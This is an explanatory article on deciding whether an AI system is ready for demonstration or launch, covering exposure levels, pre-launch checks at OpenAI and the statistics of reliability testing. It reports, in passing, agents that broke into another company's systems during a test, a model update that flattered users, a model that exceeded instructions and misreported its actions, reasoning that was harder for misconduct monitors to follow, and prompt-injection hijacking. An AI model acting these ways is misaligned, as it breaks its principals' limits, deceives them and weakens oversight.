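# Judging whether an AI system is ready for a public demonstration, and what a fair pre-launch evaluation should cover

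## What a public demonstration is and how a launch is decided

Companies and research groups that build AI systems may show them to outsiders in a short film, on a conference stage, to a few invited customers, or by opening the system to anyone who signs up. Each time, someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to decide whether the system is ready. That person already knows that the system works when the team uses it, but this is weaker evidence that it will work for outsiders if they will use it in ways the team has not tried.

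A demonstration shows people outside the team that a system can do something. Validation means gathering evidence that the system does what its developer claims, at a stated rate and under stated conditions. For example, if an assistant built to book train tickets books one correctly on stage, the audience learns that it can do so. Validation is needed to find out how often it picks the wrong day, or what it does with a passenger's money when a booking fails halfway.

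A system is ready when the evidence supports showing it to a particular audience in a particular way, so there is no single threshold for readiness. The ticket assistant may be ready for a film, where a bad take means losing an afternoon, but far from ready for travellers who will bear the consequences of its mistakes.

### Levels of exposure

Showings fall into six levels of exposure, meaning how much outsiders control. The examples below illustrate each level using the ticket assistant.

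| Level | Example | Who chooses the inputs | Who sees the failures | Who may suffer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited video | A two-minute film of the assistant booking a journey | The developer, who can also discard takes | The team alone | Viewers who buy or invest on a false impression |
| Rehearsed live show | An employee types a practised request on stage | The developer | The team in rehearsal; the audience only if the run on stage goes wrong | The same viewers |
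| Live show with audience requests | The presenter types in journeys that people call out | The audience, within limits the presenter sets | Everyone watching | Viewers, and anyone a request concerns |
| Supervised hands-on use | Visitors to a trade-fair stand type their own requests beside an employee | The visitor | The visitor and the employee, who can step in | The visitor, whose data or money the assistant handles |
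| Limited preview | Two hundred chosen customers book real journeys for a month | The customers | The customers, and the developer through reports and logs | The customers and the people they deal with |
| Open access | Anyone can sign up | Anyone, including people who mean harm | Users, who may not notice; the developer sees a part | Users and people who have never used the system |

At the third level, outsiders start to control the inputs, and rehearsing loses much of its value. Who knows about the failures changes less steadily from level to level. Only the makers of a filmed demonstration know about the discarded takes. Under open access, the failures are spread across many users, some of whom will mistake a wrong answer for a right one, and the developer has to work out the overall pattern from complaints, ratings and logs.

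A developer can release one model at two levels at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a narrower preview for a small group of testers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Caution was one motive for starting small, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited release would also give the company time to add computing capacity for a very large model. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about inferring how confident a developer is from the level it picks.

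The level of exposure also doesn't measure danger when a system can act by itself. In July 2026, while running a cybersecurity test with no audience, OpenAI agents (programs in which a model carries out actions as well as writing text) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Why the same request can get different answers

A request that succeeded in rehearsal may get a different answer on the day of the demonstration. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and different draws lead to different texts. Developers can turn a setting called temperature down to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but answers from commercial services still vary. Thinking Machines'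 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the way servers group requests. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order affects the total. For example, a computer gets 0 for (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1. A small difference of this kind can change which token is most probable, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the change looks random to them.

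Other causes of variation lie outside the model's arithmetic. A system that searches the web or reads files works on material that keeps changing. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that a single run of a coding agent can depend on hundreds of tool calls, on network responses and on temporary faults. The model's input also includes the earlier part of the conversation and anything the product has stored about the user from previous conversations, so two people who type the same question can give the model different inputs. The developer may also have changed the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch, and acknowledges that the company did not announce one of them in advance because it expected the effect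 to be subtle. Repeated-run experiments measure how large such differences are.

### The checks before a launch, as of May 2025

That 2025 account also describes how OpenAI decided on launches at the time. The company wrote it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, so it had reason to be specific about the gaps in its procedure. The procedure applied to a candidate model, the version being considered for launch. A candidate often combined many small training changes that the team had first tested separately.

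Before any user saw the candidate model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which tested it on fixed sets of tasks covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be to people. Such scores are a good proxy only to the extent that the tasks resemble what users later ask.

Experienced staff also did spot checks, known inside the company as "vibe checks". They talked to the candidate at length without a script, to catch problems that automated tests and user statistics might miss. They worked from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, though OpenAI admits that they also relied on taste. In October 2026, OpenAI then reorganised the Model Spec around five values and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's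 *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anyone who evaluates a candidate against the new text has to judge how large a shortfall is tolerable.

Safety evaluations tested whether the candidate met a set bar. In 2025 they dealt mostly with harm a malicious user could do with the model, but they also covered its answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For its most capable models, OpenAI added tests of whether a release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also added red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the system behave badly. For big launches it published a system card, a document describing how it tested the model and what it found.

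After the safety checks, the company ran an A/B test. It gave the candidate to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Such a test shows whether people like the new version, but not whether it serves them well. It is also already a small launch, since outsiders choose the inputs and any harm is real.

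OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It used its tests for hallucination (confident statements of things that are false) and deception mainly to track progress over time. People weighed the remaining results against each other to decide whether to launch. A model that deceived users more often than its predecessor could therefore still have launched if it passed the safety evaluations and the people deciding liked its other results. OpenAI promised to start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions, and even if A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early in an "alpha" phase.

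All four checks concern the release of a model to users. The list has no entry for a film or a stage show.

### What changed by late 2026

OpenAI has published several newer descriptions, which differ from the 2025 list in what the company tests, when it tests, and what can stop a release.

Offline safety tests tend to use prompts chosen for being difficult or dangerous. Deployment simulation adds a test on prompts from recent real conversations. The developer removes the old model's answer, has the candidate write a new one, and counts how often the new answers show undesired behavior. When OpenAI described the method in June 2026, it had already used the results in some deployment decisions, but it still used the difficult prompts for launch decisions and system cards.

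The rules have become more explicit for the gravest risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Before deploying a model, OpenAI evaluates it against score levels fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but a high score does not establish one, so the company then turns to further evidence such as red teaming by human experts and more expensive outside evaluations. It also treats any one-time test of capability as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later draw more out of the same model. The company holds a model back until safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, then records why it accepted that risk and the conditions under which its reasoning might fail. People still decide whether a model has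 crossed a threshold, using the scores as part of what the Framework calls "a holistic judgment". The Framework does not cover tone, everyday accuracy or most of what a user would call quality.

The first blocking test now comes earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developer intends) that a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it. Besides misuse by malicious users, the tests reported for the launch covered whether Astra stayed within its authorised scope, whether it took destructive actions in browsers and office software, whether instructions planted by attackers could hijack it, and how it treated users under 18. Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide than the previous model's for the automated monitors that look for misconduct. OpenAI still released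 the model, citing better alignment results overall and adding monitoring whenever the released model uses tools. A poor result on a test in the safety report therefore does not by itself stop a launch. Fortune also reports a US government review before release, which the 2025 account did not include.

By November 2026, the launch decision had become the last in a series. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, which leaves open how often either body steps in.

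OpenAI promised in 2025 that a model's behaviour could stop its launch, and there is some evidence that it now can. In September 2026 the company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then report its actions inaccurately, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). She gave no figure for the bar in that statement, so an outsider cannot tell whether the decision was based on a fixed threshold or a judgement.

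Anthropic, a rival laboratory, has also restricted internal use. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, and that it has paused the general release of new advanced models.

### Three views of who can judge

One view is that the developer is best placed to judge a system because it knows the system best. The developer has the training history, the earlier versions and the private record of how people use them. OpenAI notes that outside auditors have weaker access to representative conversations.

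Others hold that someone else should check the developer's verdict, because the developer has blind spots and an interest in launching. OpenAI says it invites outside testers partly to protect against blind spots. On the interest in launching, Scripps News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" when his company held models back. Time pressure can also affect testing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI employees did not have enough time to complete tests properly.

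A third view is that only use by outsiders reveals how a system behaves. OpenAI accepts much of this for subtle problems, such as a shift in tone, which it says real-world use helps it find. The argument applies to independent auditors as much as to developers, since neither can test for uses nobody has thought of yet. If this view is right, how widely a system is released may matter more than any single test, because a limited preview reveals failures while few people can be harmed by them.

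## What a demonstration can prove, and how many trials a readiness claim needs

A demonstration can support an existence claim, that the system can do the task at all, because one genuine success proves it. A rate claim, that the system succeeds in a certain share of attempts under certain conditions, needs validation, because one success is very little evidence for it. The ticket assistant's correct booking on stage would look the same whether the assistant succeeds on 95% of requests or 30%. Readiness usually depends on a rate claim, though an existence claim can be enough for a short film that doesn't suggest anything more.

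A single wrong booking refutes the claim that the assistant never makes mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the assistant gets one booking in ten wrong or one in a million. Likewise, an experiment that induces a model to tamper with its own training shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### Experiments and public displays

The sociologist Harry Collins drew a related distinction in 1988, between experiments and public displays. In an experiment, the people doing the work don't know how it will come out, and specialists may argue afterwards about what the result means. In a display, they already know the outcome, have practised producing it, and perform it to convince others. People far from the work can easily mistake a display for an experiment. Collins explains why in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. He says that "distance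 lends enchantment", so scientific work looks more decisively right or wrong to people further away from it.

Collins used two cases, both from 1984. The first was a train crash staged by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. The Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in 48-tonne steel containers called flasks. Some of the public worried that it tested only scale models, and that the official tests used lower speeds than a real accident might involve. According to *Discover*, earlier stunts in which the Board crashed and burned flasks had not reassured people. So on 17 July the Board ran a 140-tonne locomotive into a full-size flask at 100 miles per hour, in front of 2,000 spectators and live television cameras. The flask kept almost all of its internal pressure. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote the Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, as saying of anyone still in doubt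 that "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

The Board's engineers had good reason to expect this result. The guests received a brochure and a data pack, the Central Electricity Generating Board's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), which described the purpose of the crash as "to demonstrate its confidence" in transporting the fuel. The pack gave a predicted timeline of the crash in fractions of a second and reported that the flask had not leaked in any of the scale-model crashes. Blythe, Hart and colleagues, in *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*, count over a hundred tests in the programme. They report a peak force on the flask of 29 meganewtons in the crash, much less than the 75 in the official test it had already passed, a nine-metre drop onto a rigid surface.

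The Board's claim could still be true. The Board had also validated the flask with model tests and computer simulations, and had surveyed rail routes and accident statistics to estimate how likely a sufficiently violent accident was. That work supported the claim that the flasks were safe in general, whereas the crash showed that one flask had survived one collision. The engineers tried to make the collision hard by turning the joint between lid and body towards the locomotive. They also removed the wheel assemblies from the wagon under the flask. Their calculations suggested that the wagon made little difference to the peak force, but a television viewer couldn't check this. According to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*, the critics went mostly quiet after the crash, which was the effect the Board wanted.

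The second case was a deliberate plane crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hoped to make airlines use anti-misting kerosene, which is ordinary jet fuel blended with an additive that had inhibited fires in simulated impacts. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) describes how the two agencies spent more than four years preparing to crash an old Boeing 720 by remote control with this fuel in its tanks. The plane was supposed to land on its belly with its wings level, so that steel posts would slice the wings open while the cabin stayed intact. But the left wing hit the ground first and the plane swung round. A post then destroyed an engine on the right wing, and the leaking fuel caught fire at once. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely.

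The Federal Aviation Administration's summary report called the crash an "impact demonstration". By Collins's distinction it was an experiment, because nobody could be sure of the outcome and people could dispute its meaning afterwards. Supporters of the additive argued that it had prevented an even hotter fire. NASA concludes that the fuel was ineffective under real-world conditions, and the FAA dropped its plans. The crash proved that the additive could fail in an accident. It is much weaker evidence of how often the additive would have helped in the kind of crash the agencies had planned, because there was only one run, it departed from the plan, and there was no matching crash with ordinary fuel. Still, a regulator needs good evidence of a benefit before imposing a cost on every airline, and the FAA no longer had it.

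### What demonstrations are good for

A demonstration is evidence that a system can do something, and it lets outsiders see for themselves instead of taking the developer's word. Scientists have relied on demonstrations for centuries. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) describes how Robert Boyle established facts about air in the 1660s with an air pump, an expensive and temperamental machine that very few people owned. Boyle held that a result seen by only one person was not yet a matter of fact, and compared this to a murder trial, where two witnesses could convict but one could not. Experimenters therefore ran early trials of the pump in the public rooms of the Royal Society. Boyle's collaborator Robert Hooke wanted those present to sign a register of what they had seen.

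Boyle also wanted others to build pumps and repeat the experiments, and wrote long, detailed reports to help them, but he admitted that in five or six years he had heard of only one or two other pumps that worked. More witnesses to the same trial make it less likely that someone misreports it, but they add no evidence about what would happen in another trial. Outsiders who run the system themselves do provide that evidence, which is an advantage of supervised hands-on use over a stage show with a large audience.

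Software demonstrations also have to show what using the product would be like. Wally Smith interviewed experienced practitioners about the presentations they give to large organisations, and in 2009 described the IT demonstration as a "theatre of use". The presenter acts out an imagined future in which the customer's staff use the system for their own work. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in the journal issue *Tech | Demo*, set this phrase beside an older one, "theatres of proof". They add that demonstrations make abstract ideas concrete and give very different groups something they can all discuss. A buyer can learn from such a performance whether a product would suit the office at all, which they couldn't learn from a table of success rates.

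A demonstration can mislead even if nobody lies. The presenter may simulate an unfinished feature or follow the one path through the software that works well. A large audience makes this worse. *How to Demo Software for 11000 People* (2017), a presenter's account of a ten-minute slot at an Adobe conference, explains that even a short demonstration for that many people has to become something that "barely resembles" real use, since most people use software alone and more or less improvise.

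### How much a film or a live success tells

Some companies have staged parts of their demonstration films, but even an unstaged film can be close to worthless as evidence of reliability if the team chose which take to show. Suppose the ticket assistant books a journey correctly half the time, and the team films ten attempts. The chance of at least one good take is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. An assistant that gets 95% of journeys right would almost certainly produce one too, so a good take does little to distinguish the two.

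The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two possibilities. It is the probability of the evidence under one possibility divided by its probability under the other. For the film it is about 1.001 to 1, so someone who watches it should hardly change their mind about which assistant made it. With more takes, a team can get a good film from a much worse system. An assistant that succeeds one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of giving at least one good take in fifty attempts.

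A live success is better evidence because the team can't discard a failed attempt. The better assistant succeeds with probability 0.95 and the worse one with probability 0.5, so one live success favours the better assistant by 1.9 to 1. A viewer who began by thinking the two assistants equally likely should now be about 66% confident that they are watching the better one. If the audience chooses five requests and all five succeed, the ratio is 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1, and the same viewer should be about 96% confident.

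A viewer learns more from a live failure than from a live success. If the better of two assistants succeeds on 95% of requests and the worse on 50%, the worse one is ten times as likely to fail, so one failure is 10 to 1 evidence that the viewer is watching the worse assistant. Four successes and one failure are nearly balanced evidence, at about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the better assistant, but many people would think that the demonstration had mostly gone well.

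If the team behind the film disclosed that five of its ten takes were good, that result would favour the 50% assistant over the 95% assistant by about 4,000 to 1. A caption with the number of attempts and successes would therefore be far more useful than the film. A long unbroken take is a partial substitute for those numbers. If the film has to show five correct bookings in a row without a cut, the 50% assistant will succeed in only 3% of takes, but a team that records ten takes has a 27% chance of getting a usable film. With a hundred takes the chance rises to 96%, so the viewer still needs to know how many takes the team recorded.

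These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that for a given success rate, the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of the next. Five requests from an audience may not be independent. If all five people ask for a simple return ticket to Paris, an assistant that can handle one request can probably handle them all, so five successes may be little more evidence than one. The audience's requests also have to resemble those of later users, but a friendly audience may ask for easy journeys and a hostile one for journeys no customer would want.

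Even a demonstration against an opponent who is trying to win gives only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. In 2016, AlphaGo played five games against the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game long considered very hard for computers. Eckel and colleagues call the event "an AI-demonstration wrapped as a competition". AlphaGo won four games, which proved that a program could beat one of the best human players under match conditions. But if the games are treated as independent trials, four wins out of five show only, at 95% confidence, that AlphaGo would win at least 34% of such games. People who concluded that it was clearly the stronger player were relying on other evidence, such as the quality of its moves.

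### Tasks with many steps

An agent usually has to complete several steps correctly in a row. To book a train journey, it may have to read the request, search for trains, compare prices, choose a seat, enter the passenger's details and pay. If a task has ten such steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A developer who demonstrates each step separately can therefore show ten successes from a system that fails on about 40% of complete bookings.

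The steps may not be independent, which can raise or lower the success rate of the whole task. Suppose there are ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the same 5% of requests cause all the failures, 95% of bookings succeed. If each request fails at one step at most, only 50% do. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes could do better than 95%. The developer has to test complete tasks because the success rates of individual steps don't determine how often the whole task succeeds.

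### How many runs support a claim

How many complete runs are enough? Suppose a team wants to claim that its system succeeds at least 95% of the time, and it has seen no failures. A system that succeeds exactly 95% of the time gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ. The team needs enough runs for this probability to fall below 5%, so that a system at or below the target would rarely pass by luck. In general, for a target reliability r, the condition is

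rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r.

For r = 0.95 this gives 59 runs, and for r = 0.99 it gives 299. Dividing three by the failure rate the team wants to rule out gives a quick approximation, with 3 / 0.05 = 60 and 3 / 0.01 = 300.

A team can also allow a few failures, as long as it sets the number before testing starts. Each additional allowed failure means the test needs more trials.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs if none may fail | Runs if one may fail | Runs if two may fail |
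|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% reliable | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% reliable | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% reliable | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At least 99.9% reliable | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The 95% confidence means that a system that falls short of the target would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular system meets the target can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

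The formula also gives the minimum success rate a team can claim after a given number of flawless rehearsals. Ten support a claim of at least 74%, and five support a claim of at least 55%. A system that fails one time in five could still plausibly get through ten rehearsals without a problem, though the team may feel very confident by then.

A test that allows no failures can also be unfair to a good system. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. If the test allows two failures in 124 runs, the same system has an 87% chance of passing, while a system that succeeds 95% of the time or less still has at most a 5% chance. Longer tests that allow some failures are therefore fairer to the developer and protect users just as well, but they cost more to run.

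How the team runs the trials matters as much as how many it runs. If it sees a failure, changes the prompt and starts again, the earlier successes came from a different system and shouldn't count towards the total. If it simply restarts until it gets 59 successes in a row, any system with a decent success rate will pass eventually. Choosing the best of many versions can also produce a perfect record by luck. Suppose a team tries twenty versions, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, and runs each one ten times. The chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 90%, so that record is poor evidence that the version is better than the others. The team needs fresh runs of the version it has chosen.

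### Where the counts break down

The counts hold only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will later receive. They were writing about conventional software, but the point applies to any system that outsiders will use. Software's reliability depends on its environment, so an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

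Rehearsals are particularly weak evidence here, because a team tends to rehearse requests it has already made work. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 99% of rehearsed requests but only 70% of others, and one visitor in five asks for something the team has rehearsed. Visitors will then see it succeed about 76% of the time. More rehearsals would give the team a more precise estimate of the 99%, but it needs to know the 76%. A fair evaluation has to establish several kinds of validity, including whether test inputs match real ones.

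Repeated runs of the same request can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A team that tries twelve journeys five times each has sixty runs, which seem enough to claim 95% reliability if all of them succeed. But if the assistant either always handles a given journey or always fails on it, the team has effectively run only twelve tests, which support a claim of about 78% if all succeed. If every journey instead succeeds on some runs and fails on others, the repeats do add information. Researchers use consistency metrics to measure where a system lies between these two cases.

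A person or a program also has to decide whether each run succeeded. If an automatic checker misses half of the failures, 299 runs marked as successful support a claimed success rate of only about 98%, not 99%. Running more trials doesn't correct the checker's mistakes.

### Failures too rare for testing

If a failure could kill people, a rate of one in a hundred is far too high. Littlewood and Strigini start from much stricter requirements, such as a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical aircraft equipment. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years. The question is whether anyone can show that software meets this limit before it is used.

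They suppose that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that the observer had no useful opinion about its failure rate beforehand. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours, the tester would first have to watch a billion hours of perfect operation, or about 114,000 years. An observer can claim more only by relying on a strong belief that comes from outside the test. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours after testing for 1,000 essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins. According to the paper, classical statistics gives much the same answer unless the prior belief is extremely strong.

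*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), reaches a similar conclusion about driverless cars. It found that clear statistical evidence of safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Such figures follow roughly from the death rate on American roads, which is about one for every 100 million miles driven. The rule of dividing three by the failure rate means that driverless cars would have to cover 300 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance.

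Showing that the cars are somewhat better than people takes even more driving. Suppose they cause 20% fewer deaths. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause H deaths, the cars cause about 0.8H, but chance makes that count vary by roughly its square root. To detect the difference at 95% confidence, 0.2H has to be at least 1.645 × √(0.8H), which gives H ≈ 54 and a distance of 5.4 billion miles. Even then, chance would hide the improvement in about half of such trials. If the cars cause only 5% fewer deaths, the distance rises to about 100 billion miles.

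The number of trials needed depends heavily on which event a tester counts. Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars* quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not permit statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. The safety engineer Peter Bishop read from one of RAND's graphs that about a million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year. Both can be right, because crashes are far more common than deaths. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that Bishop's figure holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often, so a million miles on sunny motorways would not be enough.

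One way to try to get round the problem is to keep testing and repairing the system until failures become rare, but progress slows as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run before failing again. After the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

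A second approach is to have another system catch the first one's mistakes. If two systems each fail on 5% of requests and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.25%. But some requests are harder than others, so when one system fails on a request, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose one request in ten is hard, and each system fails on a random half of the hard requests and none of the easy ones. Each still fails on 5% of all requests, but both fail on 2.5%, ten times the earlier figure. In experiments with separately written programs, adding a second version helped, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

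Developers can also point to their record. If a team's method has worked on all of its previous n projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it works on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five successful launches this is 6/7, or 86%. This estimate is generous, since it treats the new product as similar to the old ones, and there is no good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Good methods, a good record and a long test without failures together support a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that the combination still fell well short of the strictest requirements.

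Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found that their basic message still held, although cheap computing had made it possible to simulate far more testing. The main doubt then shifts from the number of tests to whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence someone can collect about it.

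Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject this use of probability altogether. They think nobody can put a meaningful number on design faults, and that asking for one wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others accept the argument and draw the comfortable conclusion that regulators were right to certify systems without a demonstration of such low failure rates, since nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a probability can also express how little anyone knows. A calculation that leaves everyone with low confidence before launch is useful because it shows them what they would be accepting.

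According to its catalogue record, the RAND report by Kalra and Paddock responded to the same limits by calling for new testing methods and adaptable regulations. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a society could hold some systems to a less strict requirement at first, while it gains experience with them. It would then have to decide openly how much risk is acceptable, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

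## Repeated-run experiments on unstable behaviour

Suppose two versions of the ticket assistant each book 60% of journeys correctly. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of journeys and always fails on the rest. The second has a 60% chance of success on any journey. A team could find the journeys the first version fails on and block them, or keep them out of a live demonstration. This wouldn't work for the second version, because a booking that succeeded in rehearsal would still have a 40% chance of failing in the demonstration.

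Both versions have the same average success rate, so testers have to run each task several times to tell them apart. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues did this at Princeton University in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

### How the Princeton experiment worked

The researchers used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

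Each model tried each task five times under the same conditions. The team set the temperature to zero to remove sampling randomness, except for reasoning models, whose providers don't let users set it. The team then repeated the tasks with rephrased instructions, with faults in the agent's tools, and with changes to the data format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the runs for broken rules and harmful errors.

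The team calculated twelve metrics from these runs, in four groups that recur in the safety engineering of aircraft, reactors and cars. Each metric ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | Low for all models |
| Consistency | Action types | Whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions | Much better than for order |
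| Consistency | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order | Worse than for types |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether repeated runs cost about the same | Large swings, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives tool faults | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives changed data formats | Near the maximum for most models |
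| Robustness | Prompts | How much accuracy survives rephrasing | Large differences between models |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the actual result | Better on τ-bench, little change on GAIA |
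| Safety | Compliance | How many tasks involve no broken rule | Better in recent models |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen | Mostly low to moderate harm |

### Outcome consistency

If an agent passes a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². A task scores 0.64 if the agent passes it either 90% or 10% of the time, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The metric measures how reliably a user will get the same result again, whether or not that result is good. The first ticket assistant averages 1 over all journeys, and the second averages 0.04.

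Five runs make an agent look somewhat steadier than it is. An agent with an even chance of passing a task can't pass exactly half of five runs, so its measured score can never be 0 and averages 0.2. Measuring over k runs raises the expected score by 4p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true pass rate. With five runs, the expected score for a task with a 90% pass rate rises from 0.64 to about 0.71.

A launch team also has to read outcome consistency alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. But smaller models may also fail more consistently, and the researchers favour consistent failure as the explanation for why some models became more consistent on harder tasks.

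### Passing once and passing every time

Researchers often summarise repeated runs in one of two ways. Pass@k is the chance that an agent passes a task at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it passes all k. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs will pass at least one of five runs 99.97% of the time, but it will pass all five only 33% of the time. To pass all five 90% of the time, it would need to succeed on about 98% of runs.

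Pass@k is the right figure when someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, as when a programmer runs automatic tests on several versions of some code. Pass^k is closer to what a customer needs from an assistant that spends money. It also fits a live show where the presenter plans to run the same booking in front of five audiences.

The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 depends on how consistent the agent is. An agent that always passes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 80% on both. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again.

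Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend counting how often all k runs leave the right records behind and cause no side effects. By that standard, a run fails if the assistant books the right train but cancels the customer's other ticket.

### Reliability rose far less than accuracy

The Princeton team averaged consistency, robustness and the Brier score to get an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Models from all three companies showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

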